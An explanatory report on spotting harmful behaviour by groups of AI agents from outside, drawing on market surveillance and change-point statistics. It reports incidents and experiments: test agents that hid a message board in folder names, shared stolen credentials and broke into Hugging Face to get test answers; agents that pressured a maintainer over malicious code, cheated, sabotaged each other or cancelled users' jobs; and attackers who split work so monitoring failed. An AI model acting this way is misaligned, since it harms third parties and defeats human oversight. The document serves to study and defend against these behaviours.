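# Monitoring black-box AI agents from outside: what stock-market safeguards show about early warning

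## What does it mean to monitor AI agents from outside?

Black-box monitoring means watching an AI agent's outputs, messages or transactions without access to its weights (the numbers set by training), its prompts (the instructions it runs on) or its reasoning. Regulators, marketplace operators and rival companies usually have no other way to monitor agents they don't own. Much of the harm they might worry about comes from groups of agents, which can do damage even when each agent looks ordinary, and the observer has to notice in time to intervene. Supervisors of electronic markets have faced a similar problem for decades, since they watch the orders and trades of private trading programs but do not normally see the code.

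### Agents and their owners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) inside software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the result and plans again. A chatbot that only recommends a flight is not an agent in this sense, but it would be if it went on to compare fares, pick a seat and pay.

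Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small experiment in which such agents acted for different people. In December 2025, the company, which makes the Claude models, gave each of 69 employees an agent and $100 to spend, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings in the office chat system. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without anyone approving the deals along the way.

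Commercial versions are arriving. Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets AI agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that by November rival AI firms were writing common protocols so that their agents could communicate. Agents can also interact without communicating. Large retailers already run pricing agents that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, so each agent reacts to the others' output. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect an economic layer of such agents, operating at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight.

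Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other, and that most public-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. Some of the contact between different owners' agents is therefore unplanned. For example, a company may set up a customer-service agent for human customers, and a customer may send their own agent instead.

### Why the inside stays closed

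The most obvious reason is that companies competing on their models disclose less about their data and designs to keep an advantage, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found 23 of them fully closed at the product level. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information.

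Privacy is a second, more respectable reason for owners to withhold prompts and logs. These may contain a customer's bank details, which the owner may have no right to pass on. Even organisations that want to cooperate face this problem. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

Responsibility for an agent may also be split among several organisations. One firm may train the model, another build the agent around it, and a third deploy it to its own customers. Staufer and colleagues describe a business platform whose owner cannot foresee how customers will use their agents, while the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. No single party there could open the whole system to an inspector, even if it wanted to. When two such systems interact, each organisation's logs cover only its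 own part of the interaction.

An outsider may not know that an agent is present. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in the index have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and that six of the 30 mimic a person's browser when they visit websites.

### Four grades of outside access

Auditors commonly sort access into white-box, grey-box and black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's maker can examine the weights and training data. The firm that deployed the assistant can go through its prompts and logs. A regulator has only the inputs and outputs and must guess at the cause from the assistant's behaviour, so its conclusion about the same event is much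 less certain.

The regulator's end of that scale needs finer divisions for monitoring groups of agents, because outsiders differ a good deal in what they can see.

A watcher who sees **aggregate outcomes only** has totals and averages, such as prices, volumes or numbers of complaints. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms (of an older kind, not language models). A figure like that can show that something has changed, but not which station moved first, whether the others followed, or whether they communicated. Averages also take time to move, so someone who watches only averages will tend to notice changes late.

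A watcher who can see **public messages or transactions** can follow individual events. Riegler and Gautam examined 72 hours of public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Public posts don't reveal private messages or who owns the accounts. They also don't show what readers did next, which makes it hard to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

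**Full logs with identities** give the watcher a time-stamped record of every action and message, each tied to a responsible owner. For marketplaces that several organisations share, Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the log of its own agents' actions and that a common identity system join the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would class part of this as grey-box, but it still counts as black-box monitoring as long as the record excludes prompts and reasoning.

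Project Deal shows how much a full record adds. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and, in two of the runs, gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when the weaker model sold it and $65 when the stronger one did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, 4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale. Anthropic could see the gap because it had the records of all four runs and knew which model each agent used. An outside supervisor with full logs would have the records but, in most cases, wouldn't know which models the agents used.

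Even full logs don't record why participants act as they do. Two sellers who raise their prices together produce the same entries whether each is counting on the other to follow or both are paying more for supplies. Logs also miss whatever happens on unrecorded channels, and a signature proves only that a participant vouches for its account, which may be false.

A watcher with **the right to send test queries** can provoke behaviour instead of waiting for it. Evaluators of AI models usually call this black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to query a system and analyse its responses. In a honeypot test, for example, the tester gives an agent the same task several times and changes only the stated conditions, saying in one version that an evaluation is under way and in another that nobody is monitoring. If the agent behaves worse when supposedly unwatched,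 its good conduct elsewhere is weak evidence.

Test queries usually go to one agent at a time, so they miss how it behaves among the other agents it meets in use. A provider can also update the model without notice after the test, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Access often depends on the developer's goodwill. The right to send queries does not include access to the logs, so a supervisor may well have one without the other.

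### Dangerous collective dynamics

Collective dynamics are group behaviours that arise from the interaction of agents and may not appear in any single agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Current safety methods govern how one model responds to one input. When each model's output becomes the next model's input, small deviations can feed back and grow, even if every response passes its own check.

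In a cascade, one agent's error or action sets off the next agent's, and the damage grows down the chain. Barrak studied a chain made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A monitor with good time stamps may be able to see a cascade as a sequence.

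Herding, which does not require a chain, happens when many agents respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time, and their combined response disturbs the thing they are responding to. For example, if one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, a large population of shopping agents might switch to it overnight. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the rush, the agents all leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle starts again. Shared models make this more likely, since agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Herding is hard to monitor because sensible agents also move together when there is real news.

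Collusion is coordination among agents for their own or their owners' gain at the expense of others, typically by keeping prices above the competitive level. The agents may agree on it openly in messages, signal in a hidden code, or arrive at it tacitly as each learns from the others' prices that undercutting is unprofitable. Unlike a cascade, collusion can keep prices steady and only slightly too high.

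The last kind is the spread of a harmful technique or a false belief. An agent picks up a way round some rule, a planted instruction or a mistaken "fact", and passes it on. Lee and Tiwari use the term "prompt infection" for instructions that make each agent that reads them repeat them to the next. Beliefs also spread, and in one experiment on group debate, a single persuasive, malicious agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Spread differs from a cascade because the same item gets copied, whereas in a cascade the consequences change and build up from step to step. Bisconti and colleagues suggest measuring spread by "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half the agents.

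Real episodes can combine all of these. A false report might spread among trading agents and cause them to sell as a herd, which could start a cascade among others that follow the price. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, treats both collusion and cascading failures as phenomena of whole populations. It calls for methods that still work when the monitor sees only part of the traffic and the agents have many different owners.

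### What counts as early

An alarm is early if it leaves enough time to act before serious harm. Three durations settle whether it does. The detection delay, *D*, runs from the start of the dangerous change to the alarm. The response time, *R*, runs from the alarm until some countermeasure takes effect. The time to harm, *H*, runs from the start of the change until the damage becomes serious. The alarm is early when

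*D* + *R* < *H*.

Whether an alarm is early depends on how long the response takes. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, a harmful instruction enters through one agent, and the number of affected agents doubles every ten minutes. If serious harm means that half the population is affected, it occurs after about 90 minutes. A monitor that raises the alarm once 50 agents are affected does so after about 56 minutes, which leaves about 34 minutes to respond. That is enough time for an automatic block on messages that takes a minute, but not if three companies have to get their lawyers on a call first.

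So whether a warning comes early enough depends on the response as much as on the monitor, and outsiders are badly placed to respond. They have to find out who owns the agent and then persuade the owner to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once. Reid and colleagues add that failures can spread through a system of agents faster than people can intervene, and that once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, the owner cannot undo the deal alone.

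To gain time, a marketplace can lengthen *H* by imposing a delay before transactions become final. A monitor can also shorten *D* by going off at weaker signs, but it will then raise more false alarms (alarms when nothing dangerous is happening).

### Why compare with markets?

Trading firms guard their programs for much the same reasons that AI companies guard their models, so exchanges and regulators supervise trading mainly by looking at orders and trades. The grades of access carry over fairly well. Anyone can look up the level of a share index. Subscribers to an exchange's data feed see individual orders and trades without names. Supervisors can use an audit trail, a time-stamped record of orders and trades that identifies the accounts behind them. Only test queries lack a close counterpart, since a supervisor does not normally place orders in a live market to see how other people's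 programs react. The collective dynamics are also similar, and herding and collusion occurred in markets long before computers. The comparison is fair but inexact, because market behaviour is recorded as prices and quantities at known venues, while much of what AI agents do has no price or venue.

An order book is an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, sorted by price. Suppose a stock's order book holds offers to buy 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.90. Someone who sells 400 shares gets $10.00 for each, but someone who sells 1,500 at once uses up all three offers and gets only $9.90 for each of the last 500.

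Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price. It is high when many offers are close to the current price, and it can vanish quickly because traders are mostly free to withdraw their offers. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often, hold little inventory and react in fractions of a second, so they can withdraw their offers almost at once.

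A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Futures on a share index let a trader bet on the whole market, or insure against its fall, with one order. Their price and the prices of the underlying shares stay close because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The same trading can quickly spread a sudden fall from one to the other.

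## What harmful group behaviour have AI agents shown, and who noticed?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of AI agents doing harm as a group, and one of three incidents that Anderson (2026) collects in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In another, agents running on an Anthropic model coordinated during a British government test. In the third, a hacking group used Anthropic's agents for espionage.

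Only the espionage happened during ordinary commercial use. The OpenAI and British cases began as tests and then reached real systems and people. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards of its commercial products, so that case is weaker evidence of how deployed agents behave. The incidents also don't show how the same agent behaves when working alone, as some laboratory experiments do.

### A message board nobody had planned

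OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hard test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without unrestricted internet access. But the agents fetched software from a shared internal server to which they could also write files. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own.

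By late June, agents were using this message board to share hacking techniques and login credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but within three days agents had set up a new board, where they wrote messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with two staff members of the evaluator METR. Axios reported that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They wanted the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in using leaked credentials and software flaws, and copied private code and data.

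People at OpenAI had several chances to catch this. The dates below come from OpenAI's report, and the day counts start from the note of 12 May.

| Date | Day | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approx.) | 14 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
| 27 June | 46 | A security tool flagged unusual network traffic, which staff traced to the hacking test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
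| 5 July | 54 | Heavy use by the agents had knocked out the server, and staff found that an intruder had administrator rights | OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | 68 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

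Serious harm occurred about 60 days after the first note on the first board. Someone at OpenAI had seen the board after 14 days, but nobody acted on the discovery. The second board left much less time for a warning. Confidential data from Hugging Face first leaked about two and a half days after the board's first message. The alert that made OpenAI stop the test came nearly eleven days after that message, more than a week after the leak. OpenAI responded fairly quickly once it began to act.

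Even that alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the connection a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's forensic work.

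Hugging Face, the real outsider here, noticed the July break-in. OpenAI's chronology doesn't give the exact date, but it was no later than the announcement of 16 July, about five days after the first leak. Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its own machines but not the message board, and it could not tell from the traces alone how many agents were involved or who owned them. An earlier sign had appeared on its platform on 26 May, when some of OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials to create repositories there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July break-in, and to Hugging Face it would probably have looked like any other misuse of a leaked password.

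The alerts inside OpenAI came from network traffic, a server failure and account activity, so black-box signals were available all along without anyone having to read an agent's reasoning. But OpenAI did not understand what they meant. It admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. It believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and does not say how many false alarms the system raises. An outsider couldn't run such a monitor.

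Some of the danger was visible in single agents. On 8 May, before the board existed, an agent working alone tried to break through to the internet because its task depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

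Acting as a group made these tendencies far more dangerous. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, and agents in separate test runs reused break-in methods that others had worked out. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds for continuing the attack. Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. Testing agents one at a time could have revealed their willingness to cheat, but would have missed how they shared credentials and break-in methods.

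### Two incidents with thinner records

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of an open-source program to accept malicious code. This happened during a cybersecurity test, but the maintainer was real. Copies of the model in different test runs had also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

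Much of this was public. The maintainer saw the requests, and anyone could have opened the repositories, although an outsider would have had to work out that the accounts belonged together. A single agent could have pressured the maintainer, but sharing accounts and repositories required several. Anderson does not say who noticed first or how long the coordination had lasted.

The espionage case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models. The hackers had one Claude agent break the campaign into small, harmless-looking jobs and gave these to other Claude agents. Because the harm was spread across many jobs, neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring worked as intended. The danger came almost entirely from the combination of jobs, which people had arranged on purpose, so the case shows how a group of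 agents can hide a human plan, not how agents go wrong on their own. A victim would have seen an intrusion but not how the work was divided. Anderson gives no detection time for this incident either.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites news reports that OpenAI agents took over a public German wiki in spring 2026 and that the takeover stayed secret for weeks. The paper doesn't say who discovered it or when. There may be other cases.

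### Competing for computing time

Laboratory studies can repeat a situation many times and change one thing about it. They are less useful for understanding detection, because the researchers judged outcomes from records that no outside supervisor would have in full and did not measure how soon an observer could have raised an alarm.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents compete for one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Each agent had the same job, a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour one. The processor was cheap for 20 hours, after which no agent could afford it. An agent that finished a stage could go to the back of the queue and move one other agent to the front.

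The queue started in the order A, B, C. In four of six trials, agent A promoted another agent after its first stage, and it always chose C. C often promoted A in return. When promotion was free, A and C tended to finish both stages while B failed to complete its job. When promotion cost $80, the alliance between A and C did not last.

In its reasoning, A sometimes described C as an ally. In other trials, A wrote only that the move would unsettle its competitors without disadvantaging itself. The queue record would show the favouritism but not the reason for it.

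Whether the alliance was harmful depends on what one measures. If the agents had kept to the original order, their first stages would have taken 18 cheap hours in total. The remaining two hours would have been too few for any second stage, so no agent would have completed its job. The alliance got two jobs done by putting B at a disadvantage. A supervisor who counted completed jobs would have recorded an improvement, but one with the queue record could have seen other agents repeatedly overtake B.

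In another experiment, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total *T* came to more than 20, the server cut every request by the same factor:

amount received = amount requested × (20/*T*)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If they all ask for 8, the total, *T*, is 40 and each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so half the server's capacity goes to waste. Each round, the agents received figures on allocations and cuts, but some still refused to ask for less. Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, including one that ranked staying within capacity above the agent's own results, and none eliminated the problem.

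Each request is within the rules, so this danger comes only from the group as a whole. It is also very easy to monitor, because an observer only has to add up the requests and compare the total with the limit.

False reports are harder to catch. In a simulated drone survey, one agent had the full map and passed the values of map squares to another. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 values it passed on were wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret this as deception for gain, though their count does not separate lies from mistakes. Only one agent was at fault, but an observer would have needed the map to notice, because the wrong values were usually only one point off.

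The experiments in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) were small, with three to ten runs in most conditions, and the researchers wrote the rules that made the alliance advantageous. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. The results show that harmful group behaviour can occur, including price collusion among sellers, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur in practice.

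### When safety is nobody's job

In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents had five rounds to divide three compulsory tasks among themselves, with no scarce resource to compete for. When two of the tasks paid badly, each agent waited for the others to take them, so the project failed in all three runs.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem by comparing a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming task. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

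In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers tested five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, programs written by teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

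On the other programming task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another, and tests of the single agent don't predict the result either.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm than it would alone. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the average gap in the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The explanation worked less well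 for the recommender, holding up consistently only for Opus 4.7. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

This is the clearest evidence of a danger that comes from working as a group, because the same model did better alone. It is also awkward to monitor, because the warning sign is a missing step. Each programmer completes its own part as instructed and may do nothing that looks suspicious. An outsider could test the program on some patient records and measure the missed cases, but only once it was finished. Someone with the activity log could notice earlier that nobody had run the whole program, if they knew to look for that.

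Group chats and mutual review did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues gave each user a separate agent, which is closer to having agents with different owners. They tested five models on 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for a limited resource, and compared the separate agents with a single coordinator that served all the users.

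In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing, and this was more common in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

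Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an observer who raised an alarm at every cancelled job would mostly flag runs that went better for the group, even though some users had lost their work.

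Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents slightly different goals for the same codebase, such as converting it into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware.

A coordinator receives every request in one place, so part of its advantage over separate agents comes from better information. The gap between them therefore does not by itself prove bad behaviour. Clearer instructions can also close the gap. In simulated scheduling at a fully booked clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents successfully served 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, but the teams reached 95.3% with clearer instructions.

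Paliskara and colleagues also had personal assistants place group orders and bookings in which one user had made a special request. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in the text that agent was working from in only 47–67% of these runs, because agents often went ahead before the message reached them. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block. An outside observer with only a log of sent messages would have missed the problem, because the log would show that the agent had been told.

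## Why do faster alarms produce more false ones?

A monitor that goes off at weaker signs raises more false alarms because the start of a dangerous change often looks like ordinary variation in behaviour. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection, and statisticians have worked out the length of that delay for simple cases.

### Adding up evidence

The problem first arose in factories, where Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in the 1920s. The chart raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside a band computed from the baseline, the record of normal behaviour. The band often extends three standard deviations either side of the average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a measurement from the average). Each alarm depends only on the latest measurement, so a small but lasting change can go unnoticed for a long time.

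In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the evidence. For each observation, the monitor compares how likely that value would be after the dangerous change with how likely it is in normal times. The logarithm of this ratio is positive if the value fits the change better and negative if it fits normal times better. The monitor adds the logarithm to the total, *W*, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

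*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]).

Here *x*ₙ is the latest observation, *f*₀ gives the probability of each value in normal times, and *f*₁ gives its probability after the change. The alarm sounds when *W* passes a threshold, *b*. Without the reset, *W* would fall far below zero during a long quiet period, and after a real change it would have to climb all the way back before the alarm could sound.

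*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, works through an example with 20 observations of normal (bell-shaped) data, in which the true average rises by just under half a standard deviation at the eleventh. For normal data, the test amounts to subtracting a fixed allowance, here 0.25, from each value and keeping a running total. The alarm threshold of 5.597 allows one false alarm per 200 observations on average. The total reached 1.29 early on, fell back to zero and stood at 1.57 just before the change. The next three values were 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which raised the total to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm came at the third observation after the change. Every value was within three standard deviations of the average, so a control chart with the usual band would not have raised an alarm. Such quick detection was lucky, because the test takes about 22 observations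 on average to detect a shift of this size.

### The price of fewer false alarms

In the simplest case, the average of normally distributed data rises by one standard deviation. Each observation adds *x* − 0.5 to the total, where *x* is its distance above the old average in standard deviations. The total therefore tends to fall by 0.5 per observation before the change and rise by 0.5 after it.

This average rise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *I*, which measures how much information each observation carries about the change. It is the average of ln[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)] over values drawn from *f*₁. For normal data whose mean shifts by *δ* standard deviations, *I* = *δ*²/2. The total has to climb from about zero to *b*, so the delay is roughly *b*/*I* observations.

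The threshold also determines how often the alarm sounds by mistake. A total of *b* means that the recent observations are e^*b* times as likely if the change has happened as if it hasn't. Normal data can produce such a misleading run by chance, but the probability of one starting at any given observation is at most e^−*b*. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe the proof, which treats the cumulative-sum test as a series of separate tests, with a new one starting at every observation and an alarm as soon as any of them reaches *b*. The average time between false alarms, *γ*, is then at least e^*b*. To guarantee a given *γ*, one sets *b* = ln *γ*, and so

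detection delay ≈ ln *γ* / *I*.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that when false alarms are very rare, no test can do better than this in the worst case. Moustakides later showed that the cumulative-sum test has the shortest worst-case delay for any *γ*. A better test therefore can't remove the trade-off, although better data can make it less severe.

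The table compares this law with an approximation by Siegmund, which is more accurate when false alarms are fairly frequent. Bourazas gives both. All figures are numbers of observations.

| Size of shift | Average time between false alarms | Delay by the law | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1,000,000 | 28 | 24 |
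| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,000 | 1,400 | 240 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 1,500 |

The law is clearly wrong in the third row, because a monitor that gives a false alarm every 1,000 observations can't take 1,400 to detect a real change. It is much better at predicting how much delay is added by making false alarms rarer. Making them a thousand times rarer adds about 14 observations for the larger shift by either method, and roughly 1,300 or 1,400 for the smaller one.

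Even the 240-observation delay in the third row is not much use, because the monitor also goes off after 1,000 observations when nothing has changed. An alarm from it is therefore only weak evidence of a change.

A faint change delays an alarm far more than a strict limit on false alarms does. Under the law, cutting false alarms a thousandfold doubles the delay, while making the shift a tenth as large multiplies it by 100. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the same point about financial data, where faint changes take longest to detect. Someone who wants earlier warnings will therefore usually gain more by finding a measurement that responds strongly to the danger than by adjusting the threshold. More frequent observations also help. In a busy market, 14 orders may arrive in less than a second, whereas 14 weekly averages take more than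 three months to collect.

Practical monitors can fall well short of the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the shortest possible delay under the law is about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the change less than a third of the time. They took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught it, and their average delay was 56 to 66 tokens counting misses. They fell short of the limit mainly because their scores captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. They also used the model's token probabilities, which an outsider often can't get.

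### When the assumptions fail

The law assumes that observations are independent, that the watcher knows what both normal data and the change will look like, and that the change is sudden and lasting. Groups of AI agents are likely to violate all of these assumptions.

A test that assumes independent observations gives more false alarms when each value tends to resemble the one before. Bourazas applies a test that should give one false alarm per 200 observations to data with a correlation of 0.5 between successive values, and false alarms then come every 38 observations. This happens because the test treats a run of high values as new evidence each time, when it is partly the same evidence repeated. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models produce dependent data like this, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools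 feed results back into later prompts. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply the test to the prediction errors, which requires a good model of how the agents normally affect each other.

The baseline can be wrong even when there is plenty of data. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), monitors for the training of a small language model raised false alarms on all three healthy runs held back for testing, despite thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. One healthy run averaged 814.2 on the monitored statistic and the other two about 813, while the random variation within a run was only 0.5. The monitors' baseline came from some healthy runs, so they treated another healthy run as a fault. A supervisor who applied one agent marketplace's baseline to another could easily make the same mistake.

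Not knowing what the change will look like mainly causes late or missed detections. Bourazas describes a test designed to detect an upward shift of one standard deviation, with one false alarm per 200 observations. If the real shift is a quarter of that size, the test takes about 56 observations to detect it. If the average falls by the same amount, the alarm sounds only about once in 970 observations, which is less often than when nothing has changed. Similarly, a monitor that looks for unusually volatile prices would sound less often if collusion made prices unusually stable.

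Running a second test for downward shifts solves this problem, but the false alarms of the two tests add up. To keep the overall rate at one per 200 observations, each test must have a rate of one per 400. Another approach needs no description of the change. It adds up how surprising each observation is compared with healthy behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses this approach in its alarms for AI agents. Such alarms can respond to unfamiliar failures, but also to behaviour that is new and harmless.

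### Why most alarms may be false

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong nearly every time it goes off. The reason is the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among all the periods watched. Suppose that one period in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor raises the alarm in 99% of dangerous periods and 1% of normal ones. In a million periods it would produce the following:

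| | Number of periods | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the same calculation for a medical test and notes that the answer surprises most people. Catching every dangerous period instead of 99% of them would hardly change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half the alarms real.

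Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a monitor catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A human supervisor may therefore start to ignore a monitor even if it misjudges very few events.

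A false-alarm rate also means little without the period it refers to. A rate of 1% per minute produces about 14 false alarms a day, while 1% per day produces one about every three months. Itkin makes a similar point about text, where a false-alarm rate of 1% per 120-token document requires a rate of about one in 10,000 per token.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

An alarm that is correct 1% of the time may still be worth acting on. In the example, it raises the estimated probability of danger from 0.01% to about 1%, and whether that justifies a response depends on how disruptive the response would be.

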